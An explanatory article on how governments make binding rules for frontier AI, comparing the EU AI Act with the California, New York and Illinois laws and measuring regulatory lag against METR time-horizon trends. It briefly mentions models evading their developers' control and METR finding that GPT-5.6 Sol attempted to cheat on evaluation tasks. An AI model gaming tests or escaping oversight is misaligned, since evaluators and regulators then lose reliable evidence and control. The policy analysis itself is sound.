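# How governments make binding rules for frontier AI, and why the rules arrive late

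## What makes a rule for frontier AI binding

Frontier AI regulation is the effort by governments to set enforceable requirements for the most capable AI models and the companies that build them. Governments held the first global summit on frontier AI safety at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, the European Union enacted its AI Act in 2024, and New York and California passed the first US state laws on frontier models in 2025. The models change faster than a legislature can pass a bill, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. Part of the delay arises because creating a duty that a court will enforce takes much more work than stating that AI should be safe.

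### Frontier models, their makers and the harms at issue

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. General-purpose means that one model can do many unrelated tasks, such as writing software, translating a contract or answering a question about chemistry. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. Which models count as frontier changes as more capable ones appear. Epoch AI's public dataset, *Data on AI Models*, counts a model as frontier if it ranked in the top ten by training compute when it was released. That works for researchers, but a company needs to know before release whether a law covers it. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that capabilities can emerge unpredictably during training, so although capability would be the natural test, it is a poor trigger for any duty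 that starts before training does.

Most frontier laws therefore define their scope by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51* of the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which places it in the class of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, whose providers have extra duties. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also place a model below the threshold in that class.

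The tenfold difference between the two thresholds affects how many models are covered. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier rules, counted three known models above California's threshold in May 2026 and about fifteen more between the two, so the lower threshold covered roughly six times as many. Schuett and colleagues stress that compute is only a proxy for capability, and capability only a proxy for risk, and they treat the threshold as a filter for selecting models to assess more closely.

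Few companies can afford to work at this scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). It estimates that OpenAI alone had computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that companies produced over 90% of notable models in 2025. The United States produced 59 notable models and China produced 35. The chapter also finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size or training time of several of their largest systems. Legislators who want to know what a sensible safety test looks like mostly have to ask the companies that would be subject to it.

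Lawmakers have concentrated on large and sudden harms. Every US state bill that CSIS compared covers models that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and models that carry out serious crimes or cyberattacks with little human control. Most also cover loss of control, in which a model evades its developer or user. The EU's rules also cover large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights. The cyber risk is already real. Anthropic's Mythos model, which was given only a restricted release in April 2026, could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own.

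Schuett and colleagues doubt that companies can handle such risks alone. Competition pushes developers to spend too little on safety, and much of the damage would fall on outsiders and might exceed what a developer could pay. They also argue that elected governments should have a say in a technology likely to transform society.

### Six instruments in order of legal force

A binding requirement is a duty that a public authority or court can enforce with a penalty or an order. Much of what governs frontier AI is not binding in this sense. Many developers have published voluntary safety documents, but only a few jurisdictions have begun to formalise risk management requirements, according to the international expert report summarised in CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. In the table, legal force increases from top to bottom.

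| Instrument | Who writes it | Who can enforce it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The developer | The developer | A safety framework |
| Public pledge | Companies and governments together | No court or regulator | The Seoul commitments of 2024 |
| Code of practice | Experts, with companies and others, under a statute | A regulator, through the statutory duty behind the code | The EU Code of Practice |
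| Technical standard | A standards body, sometimes at a government's request | A regulator, through the statutory duty behind the standard | A harmonised standard under the AI Act |
| Agency rule | A regulator, with power that a statute grants | The regulator and the courts | A Commission act changing the AI Act's compute threshold |
| Statute | A legislature | The authority that the statute names, and the courts | The AI Act; SB 53 |

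The most important company policy here is the safety framework, a developer's written account of which severe risks it tests for, how it addresses them and when it would hold a model back. The number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The frameworks vary in quality. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers, finds that they have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Companies can also rewrite their own frameworks if they find them inconvenient.

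A pledge makes a company's commitment public. In May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, and four more joined later, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed only twelve published frameworks in December 2025. No authority could do anything about the rest. The most prominent recent pledge is the accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Duball's headline, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reflects the administration's ambition, while The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) calls the pact voluntary. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the signatories have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. They have also set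 January dates for control standards and board reviews. Deadlines make a broken promise easier to spot, but they don't give anyone the power to punish it. Companies can also pledge to meet the obligations of an existing law before they have to. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes an AI Pact that invites companies to comply with the Act's key obligations voluntarily.

Codes and standards are voluntary, but they still affect companies that decline to follow them. *Article 55*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives providers of systemic-risk models four broad duties: to evaluate the model, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to keep the model secure. Until a harmonised standard is available, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard adopted at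 the Commission's request. Following one creates a presumption of conformity, which means the law treats the provider as compliant with the duties the standard covers, to the extent it covers them, unless someone shows otherwise. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must prove to the Commission that its own means of compliance are adequate. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice, the July 2025 document that spells out these duties.

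This arrangement, in which the law sets a duty and industry and others help write the detailed means of meeting it, is called co-regulation. It is attractive because developers know things regulators do not, but it risks regulatory capture, in which the rules come to favour the regulated industry's interests over the public's.

An agency rule has legal force because a legislature has lent the agency some of its own power. The AI Act lets the European Commission amend the compute threshold by "delegated act", and SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services adopt regulations that accept equivalent federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's. Guidance can look like a rule, but it lacks this legal force. The Commission's *General FAQ* says its guidelines on these models are not legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. It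 also says the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, which gives companies a practical reason to follow them.

Statutes can carry enforceable penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models, has had the power to demand information and access to a model, require mitigation, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*. Some statutes also outrank others. In the United States, federal law can override state law, which lawyers call preemption. SB 53 is subject to federal preemption and itself overrides local ordinances on the same subject.

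A rule with legal force takes longer to make. A company can revise its framework whenever its managers agree to, but SB 53, a fairly modest statute, took almost nine months from introduction to signature.

### From a principle to a duty in five steps

If a law said only that "AI developers shall do no harm", a prosecutor could not tell which harms count. A chatbot that gives bad tax advice does harm, and so, in another sense, does one that puts a translator out of work. The developer would not know what to do differently, or which records to keep to show that it had complied. Real declarations of principle have the same defect. The Montreal Declaration, for example, instructs developers to respect people's autonomy, but *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) finds that it contains neither a specific definition of autonomy nor any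 enforcement mechanism.

Five steps close the gap, and SB 53 takes all of them.

1. Name the value. For SB 53 it is public safety.
2. Define the harm. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.
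3. Set a required action. A large frontier developer, one with over $500 million in annual revenue, must write, publish and comply with a safety framework on ten listed topics, among them capability thresholds, mitigations and the security of model weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output).
4. Specify the evidence. With each new frontier model the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
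5. Attach a sanction. The state's Attorney General, and nobody else, can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

For developers below the revenue line, the act describes an action and the evidence for it without attaching a civil penalty of its own. These developers must publish a shorter report on each frontier model and report incidents, but the penalty clause, in the text that AGORA reproduces, names only large developers.

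A requirement to "be accountable" also has to be made specific. Williams and colleagues ask who is accountable, to whom, for what, by which standards, why and through what mechanism. SB 53 is clear on most of these points, but it lets developers set their own standards. A developer breaks the law if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* fairly describes the act as an attempt to convert voluntary commitments into enforceable public accountability, but the state can hold a company only to the standards the company has set. The company may also lower those standards, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer with precise commitments arguably runs more legal risk than one with vague ones, so the law may encourage developers to keep their commitments vague.

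Nearly all the actions these laws require are procedures for assessing, documenting and reporting. Chatham House observes that nobody can assure the reliability of an AI system in an open, complex environment, because it may always encounter inputs its training did not prepare it for. No company could fulfil a duty never to fail, so the laws require procedures such as testing, which a company can perform and an inspector can check.

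Who does the testing then matters a great deal. In third-party evaluation, a body outside the company tests or audits a model or its developer. SB 53 requires large developers only to disclose how much they used it. The EU Code of Practice requires it unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the provider cannot find qualified evaluators. Industry objected that this went beyond the AI Act, according to CSIS, while Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models before release, by agreement with their developers.

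*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) shows why defining the harm requires moral choices and is not just drafting work for lawyers and engineers. At least 84 initiatives had published principles for AI by then. They largely agreed on words such as fairness and dignity, but people disagree for good reasons about what those words mean. Each stage of turning such a word into a requirement involves a new moral choice, which agreement on the word does not settle.

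California and the EU both want safe AI, but their rules cover different harms. An accident that killed forty people and injured nobody else would fall below California's threshold for catastrophic risk unless it also did a billion dollars of damage, while in the EU a single death can count as a serious incident. Mass manipulation of voters is a systemic risk under the EU code but isn't covered by California's definition. Earlier US bills set the line at 100 deaths, and California's SB 53, as passed, sets it at 50, though no engineering fact determines either number.

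Lawmakers need not take all five steps themselves, or all at once. One of the four duties in the AI Act, to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", is a principle written into statute. Breaching it already carries a fine, but what counts as "adequate" has yet to be specified. Schuett and colleagues defend this approach for frontier AI, at least at first. Specific rules give developers certainty and are cheaper to enforce, but they date quickly and encourage box-ticking, while principles adapt better. They recommend enacting mostly principles, having regulators and outside bodies closely monitor how companies comply, urgently building up regulators' expertise, and moving towards specific rules as knowledge improves.

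Schuett and colleagues' case for lighter use of rules rests on assumptions that they list. They assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, although their incentives diverge from the public interest, and that regulators can judge whether a practice is adequate even though they could not have written the rule. The case depends most on the last assumption, which is also the easiest to doubt, since an agency that lacks the expertise to write a test may also lack the expertise to recognise a bad one. Schuett and colleagues accept that heavier use of rules may be better if the assumptions fail. Under either approach, someone still has to specify what companies must do and what evidence they must provide. A legislature that leaves these details for later passes its statute sooner, but companies must then wait for a code, a standard or an agency rule before they know what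 the statute requires.

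## Where the delay comes from

The wait for a code, a standard or an agency rule is only part of the delay between a new AI capability and a requirement that a court will enforce. Scholars offer two explanations for such delays, which call for different remedies.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

In 2011, the law professor Gary Marchant and his co-authors wrote the standard account of the pacing problem. They argued that technology was speeding up while the law was, if anything, slowing down, with legislatures in gridlock, agencies struggling to revise their own rules and courts moving very slowly. As a result, some technologies are governed by outdated rules and others by none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same mismatch for AI, where the best systems improve significantly from month to month.

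David Collingridge described a different difficulty in his 1980 book, *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they cannot foresee what harm it will do. Once the harm is plain, so many firms and customers depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this Collingridge dilemma is nowhere more apparent than in AI, whose risks are hard to forecast until companies have deployed it at scale. Dependence on AI also spreads widely, because products in many sectors and countries are built on a few models.

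The pacing problem is different from Collingridge's dilemma. A parliament that could pass a bill in an afternoon would have no pacing problem, but it still wouldn't know which harms to legislate against, so faster procedure helps only once someone has that evidence. Writers often treat the two as one, as *The Moral Check* (2026) does when it cites both Collingridge and Marchant for the pacing problem.

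### Five lags and their dates

The delay divides into five lags. Recognition runs from when a capability or harm appears until a government formally proposes a law. Enactment runs from the proposal until the law is in force. Specification is the time that regulators, experts or standards bodies then need to spell out what the law requires in practice. Application is any further wait before companies must comply, and enforcement is the wait before an authority can punish those that don't. Legislators often build in the last two so that companies can prepare. For example, most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would take 18 months to start.

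*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which concerns robots, instead divides the delay into lags in observing a change, responding to it, and adjusting how its gains and losses are distributed. The five-part division suits a law that already exists, because most of its stages have dates.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Experts then spent most of a year on the Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, 1,929 days (about five years and three months) after the Commission's proposal. Specification is also unfinished because the harmonised standards are late.

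The recognition lag is the hardest to put dates on. The Commission published a white paper on AI in February 2020, and counting from then instead of from its 2021 proposal would add 427 days. But the proposal contained no duties for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months after the proposal, and the EU's legislators added those duties during the negotiations. For frontier models, much of the recognition therefore happened during the enactment stage.

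The length of a delay in days doesn't show how far AI advanced during it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a widely shared measure of that progress called the time horizon. It pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. For each model, it then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, although the model usually finishes sooner.

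METR's January revision, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), gives three doubling times: 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. METR updated the measure again in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially and gives the trend as a doubling every four months, close to the 131-day figure. The table divides each of the AI Act's lags by 196 days and by 131 days.

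| Lag | Period | Days | Doublings at 196 days | Doublings at 131 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | No agreed starting date | – | – | – |
| Enactment | 21 April 2021 to 1 August 2024 | 1,198 | 6.1 | 9.1 |
| Specification | 1 August 2024 to 10 July 2025 | 343 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Application | 10 July to 2 August 2025 | 23 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Enforcement | 2 August 2025 to 2 August 2026 | 365 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
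| Total | | 1,929 | 9.8 | 14.7 |

The choice of rate matters a lot because doublings compound. Ten doublings multiply the horizon about a thousandfold, and fifteen multiply it more than thirty-thousandfold. METR's estimates for individual models provide a rough check on the rates. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had one of 320 minutes. That is six and a half doublings in 32 months. The slower rate would give five, and the faster one seven and a half.

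California moved much faster. A state senator introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, the governor signed it 265 days later, on 29 September, and it took effect after another 94 days, on 1 January 2026. The total of 359 days equals 2.7 doublings at the 131-day rate, or four at the 89-day rate, which arguably fits 2025 better. If the count starts with the predecessor bill of February 2024, which the governor vetoed, the total rises to 694 days, or 5.3 doublings at the 131-day rate.

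SB 53 had no specification lag because it lets each developer write its own safety framework. It had no enforcement lag either, because the Attorney General could sue from the day the act took effect. California was therefore faster partly because it left out work that took the EU 343 days. Comparing only the time to enactment is fairer. The EU took more than four times as long to enact its law, but that law covers AI in general and needed the agreement of both the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

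Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test unrelated to time horizons, have also risen quickly. The test measures reasoning in interactive puzzle environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve all of the environments, while frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted, and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The change took about eight months, roughly as long as SB 53 took to go from introduction to signing. If a bill had named the test as its measure of dangerous capability in March, the measure would have been close to useless by the time the bill passed.

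### What a count of doublings leaves out

Some doublings of the time horizon require more progress than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputes the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. It finds that difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Frontier models crossed most of that easy range between early 2023 and early 2025, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act and drafting its code, so about three of the doublings in the table were relatively easy.

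The estimated doubling time of AI time horizons is fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of tasks matters more. When METR revised its task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

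A bigger problem is that the benchmark differs from real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, which is true of few jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on the benchmark with figures OpenAI and Google released on AI performance inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically, and may not be general.

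How much these objections matter to a regulator depends on the harm. They matter a lot if time horizons are used to predict, say, how fast AI will replace managers, but much less if the harm is cyberattacks, because breaking into a computer is software work and the attacker finds out at once whether it succeeded.

Parts of a law also go out of date at different speeds, which the arithmetic doesn't account for. SB 53's duty to report critical incidents is as useful after ten doublings as after one. A compute threshold goes out of date more easily because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, developers can now improve a model's capabilities by using more computation when it answers, which a threshold based on training compute does not count. The number of doublings is best read as a measure of how outdated the technical parts of a rule may be when it takes effect.

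### Why each stage runs slowly

The most basic cause of delay, in every jurisdiction, is that companies hold the evidence. Governments usually learn only what companies agree to release, which is partly why they are slow to recognize risks. In the autumn of 2026 METR had unusually close access to Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible commercial reason, and METR was free to disclose that the redactions had happened, but legislators could not check the conclusions. In June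 2026 OpenAI gave METR access to its GPT-5.6 Sol model under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report (2026) before publication.

Governments also lack people who could interpret the evidence if they had it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that some institutions struggle to build enough technical capacity to engage with AI research. Even specialists such as METR fall behind. METR needs at least one to two weeks for each time-horizon evaluation and says its capacity is limited. In mid-2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models for which it had no time-horizon figure. Staff shortages especially slow specification and enforcement, because officials must decide at those stages whether a test was good enough.

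The tests themselves are immature. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on how it scored behaviour that it classified as cheating. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures. If it counted them as successes, the horizon was more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its test. The two results are more than four and a half doublings apart, or about twenty months of progress at the 131-day rate. A law that set a limit at, for example, 100 hours would have covered the model under one scoring rule but not the other.

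These problems get worse as models improve, because testing better models requires longer tasks, which are expensive to build and to try out on people. The January set had 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and had estimated the rest. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, yet *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Evaluators can't yet rely on models to design the tests either. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. Anyone writing a detailed standard therefore has to settle on a procedure that the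 leading evaluators are still changing every few months.

The remaining cause is political. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of international AI standards, responds to the fear that if one country regulates strictly while others stay flexible, its companies may lose the global race. This fear gives each government a reason to wait for the others, and gives companies an argument to use when they lobby against a bill. Ojanen and colleagues observe that leading AI companies often promote the idea of a race, and that people frequently use it to limit oversight. They also describe the Commission's deregulatory proposals of 2025 as a response to geopolitical competition. Some of the fear may be justified, but it does not depend on whether a particular rule would slow anyone down. The same argument can delay a duty to report serious incidents, even though reporting costs a company little compared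 with training a frontier model.

### Whether some delay is useful

There is a serious case that some of the delay is worth having, because bad early rules persist. To correct a statute, a legislature usually has to renegotiate the compromise that produced it. Companies that have paid to comply may prefer to keep the rule, especially if it burdens new competitors more than them. *Position* reports critics' worry that regulation strengthens incumbents in this way. Companies and regulators also build teams around whatever test the rule names, whether or not the test still detects anything dangerous.

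The AI Act's history supports the case. If the EU had enacted the 2021 proposal within a year, the Act would have become law before ChatGPT appeared, with no duties for the kind of model that now worries regulators most. The slow negotiation gave legislators time to notice these models and add duties for them. But that was an accident, and slow negotiation is a poor thing to rely on because it also delays enforcement. The duties did not become enforceable until August 2026.

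Governments may also have more time than the pace of capabilities suggests. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, will limit how fast AI transforms society. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that in safety-critical fields the use of AI trails its invention by decades. If they are right, capabilities might double ten times before a rule arrives while what AI does in hospitals or courts changes only modestly, and a government could watch the early effects and regulate what it saw.

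Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can gain valuable time, but they want institutions to reform and object to preserving existing arrangements for their own sake. Their argument also applies to parliaments and regulators, which are likely to be slow to adapt to AI if other organisations are slow to adopt it.

The case for waiting is weakest for severe harms. A hospital has to change its procedures before AI can transform it, but a criminal can use a model to attack a power grid without waiting for anyone else to adopt AI. Frontier laws concentrate on harms like this one, and Anthropic's Mythos model shows that the cyber risk is already real. Mistakes in regulation are also easier to reverse than severe harms. A bad rule wastes money and perhaps slows useful products until someone repeals it, but nobody can reverse an attack that kills fifty people. But a bad rule might also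 fail to prevent the attack, so the severity of a harm is a reason to act early only if the early rule has a fair chance of working.

Early rules have the best chance of working when they produce evidence. A legislature can require incident reports or the publication of safety test results without knowing in advance which test is right, and these requirements supply the information whose absence creates the Collingridge dilemma. Little is lost if they turn out to be badly designed. Early law may also speed up the science it depends on. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) argues that regulatory certainty can drive technical progress, although it presents this as an interpretation of EU policy, not a measured effect. The argument for waiting is much stronger for rules that fix a technical method, such as a named benchmark or a way of scoring it.

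In 2024, Ojanen and colleagues surveyed 29 experts on European AI policy, very few of them from industry. The experts largely agreed that whether regulation stays effective as technology changes will depend more on how authorities implement and enforce it than on its scope or technical detail. A year between application and enforcement, like the AI Act's, is therefore useful if the regulator spends it hiring engineers and trying out evaluations. Otherwise, the regulator will still lack staff and reliable tests when its power to fine begins.

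## How US states passed the first frontier AI laws

California's SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose information, the easiest kind of early rule to defend while the science is unsettled. A year earlier, the state's legislators had passed a far stricter bill, which the governor vetoed. New York's legislators also passed a stricter text than the state's current law. Illinois has since required an annual audit by an outsider, one of the demanding provisions that the other two states dropped.

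### SB 1047 and its veto

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and both houses passed it by the end of August. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these (training it further) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

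Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a way to completely shut down the model and every copy the developer controlled, and a written safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That term covered mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction; mass casualties or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes by a barely supervised model; and comparably grave harms. From 2026 the developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year. Companies that rent out very large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough capacity to train a covered model.

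The bill would also have let the Attorney General sue for damages, punitive damages and court orders. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could also have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. For the cheapest model above the main threshold, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

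Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, after opposition from Silicon Valley (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

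Newsom was objecting that SB 1047 covered too little. But SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its main duties for companies with large revenues. The legislature acknowledged his point in SB 53's findings, which say that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The scope of SB 1047 therefore can't explain by itself why he rejected one bill and signed the other. The largest difference between the bills was how much they required of developers.

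### From the expert report to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. According to CSIS, the group treated transparency as the key to better research on frontier safety. It also proposed that independent experts test models and that the law protect employees who report dangers.

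Wiener's second bill, sponsored by the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, was already before the legislature. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it as an attempt to carry out the experts' recommendations, "much narrower than its predecessor" and very light-touch. The final text omitted the shutdown requirement, the ban on risky releases, the damages and the duties on computing clusters. The Senate accepted the Assembly's last amendments by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and Newsom signed the bill sixteen days later. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that he called it a blueprint for other states.

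### New York adopts California's text

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, before SB 53 was finished. That version was closer to SB 1047 and prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm (Willkie, *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act*, 2025). It covered models above 10^26 operations with computing costs over $100 million (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones (IAPP, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*).

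Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators had agreed to amend it. A New York governor can agree on amendments with the legislature and sign the original bill before those amendments pass. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces Hochul's approval memo, in which she wrote, "On the basis of this agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill." The amendment passed its second chamber on 11 March 2026, and she signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

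The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) replaces the entire original article with a new one that mostly uses the wording of California's law. It removes the ban on risky releases and cuts the maximum penalties by 90%. It also postpones the act's effective date from March 2026, 90 days after the original became law, to 1 January 2027.

Hochul negotiated these changes, but tracing them to particular companies is harder. Andrew Gounardes, the act's Senate sponsor, complained of "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms" in a press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025). Spending on that scale is evidence of pressure, but it does not show who asked for which deletion.

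Although New York gave up parts of its bill, it kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days. New York also requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, whereas California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. New York created an office inside its Department of Financial Services to run the law. Large developers must register with the office and pay its costs, and the office can write further reporting rules without new legislation.

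### What the three laws require

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The three statutes share most of their definitions word for word. New York and Illinois also copied SB 53's thresholds of 10^26 operations for a frontier model and $500 million in annual revenue for a large developer.

The New York and Illinois laws impose the same main duties as SB 53: a safety framework on the same ten topics, a published report on each new frontier model, and incident reports. In all three states, a large developer must also review its framework every year and, normally every three months, send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removes.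 The table shows where the laws differ, based on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's amending bill and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 |
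| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff who handle critical safety risks | None in the act | Staff who handle critical safety risks; general whistleblower law also extended |
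| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Some published summaries of these laws contain errors. CSIS gives the Illinois reporting period as 15 days, but the statute sets 72 hours. It also gives SB 53 a start date of January 2027, but that law has applied since January 2026. Sources disagree on when Pritzker signed the Illinois law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives 7 July, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives 6 July. The earlier date was a Monday, which fits the signing day reported in the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*.

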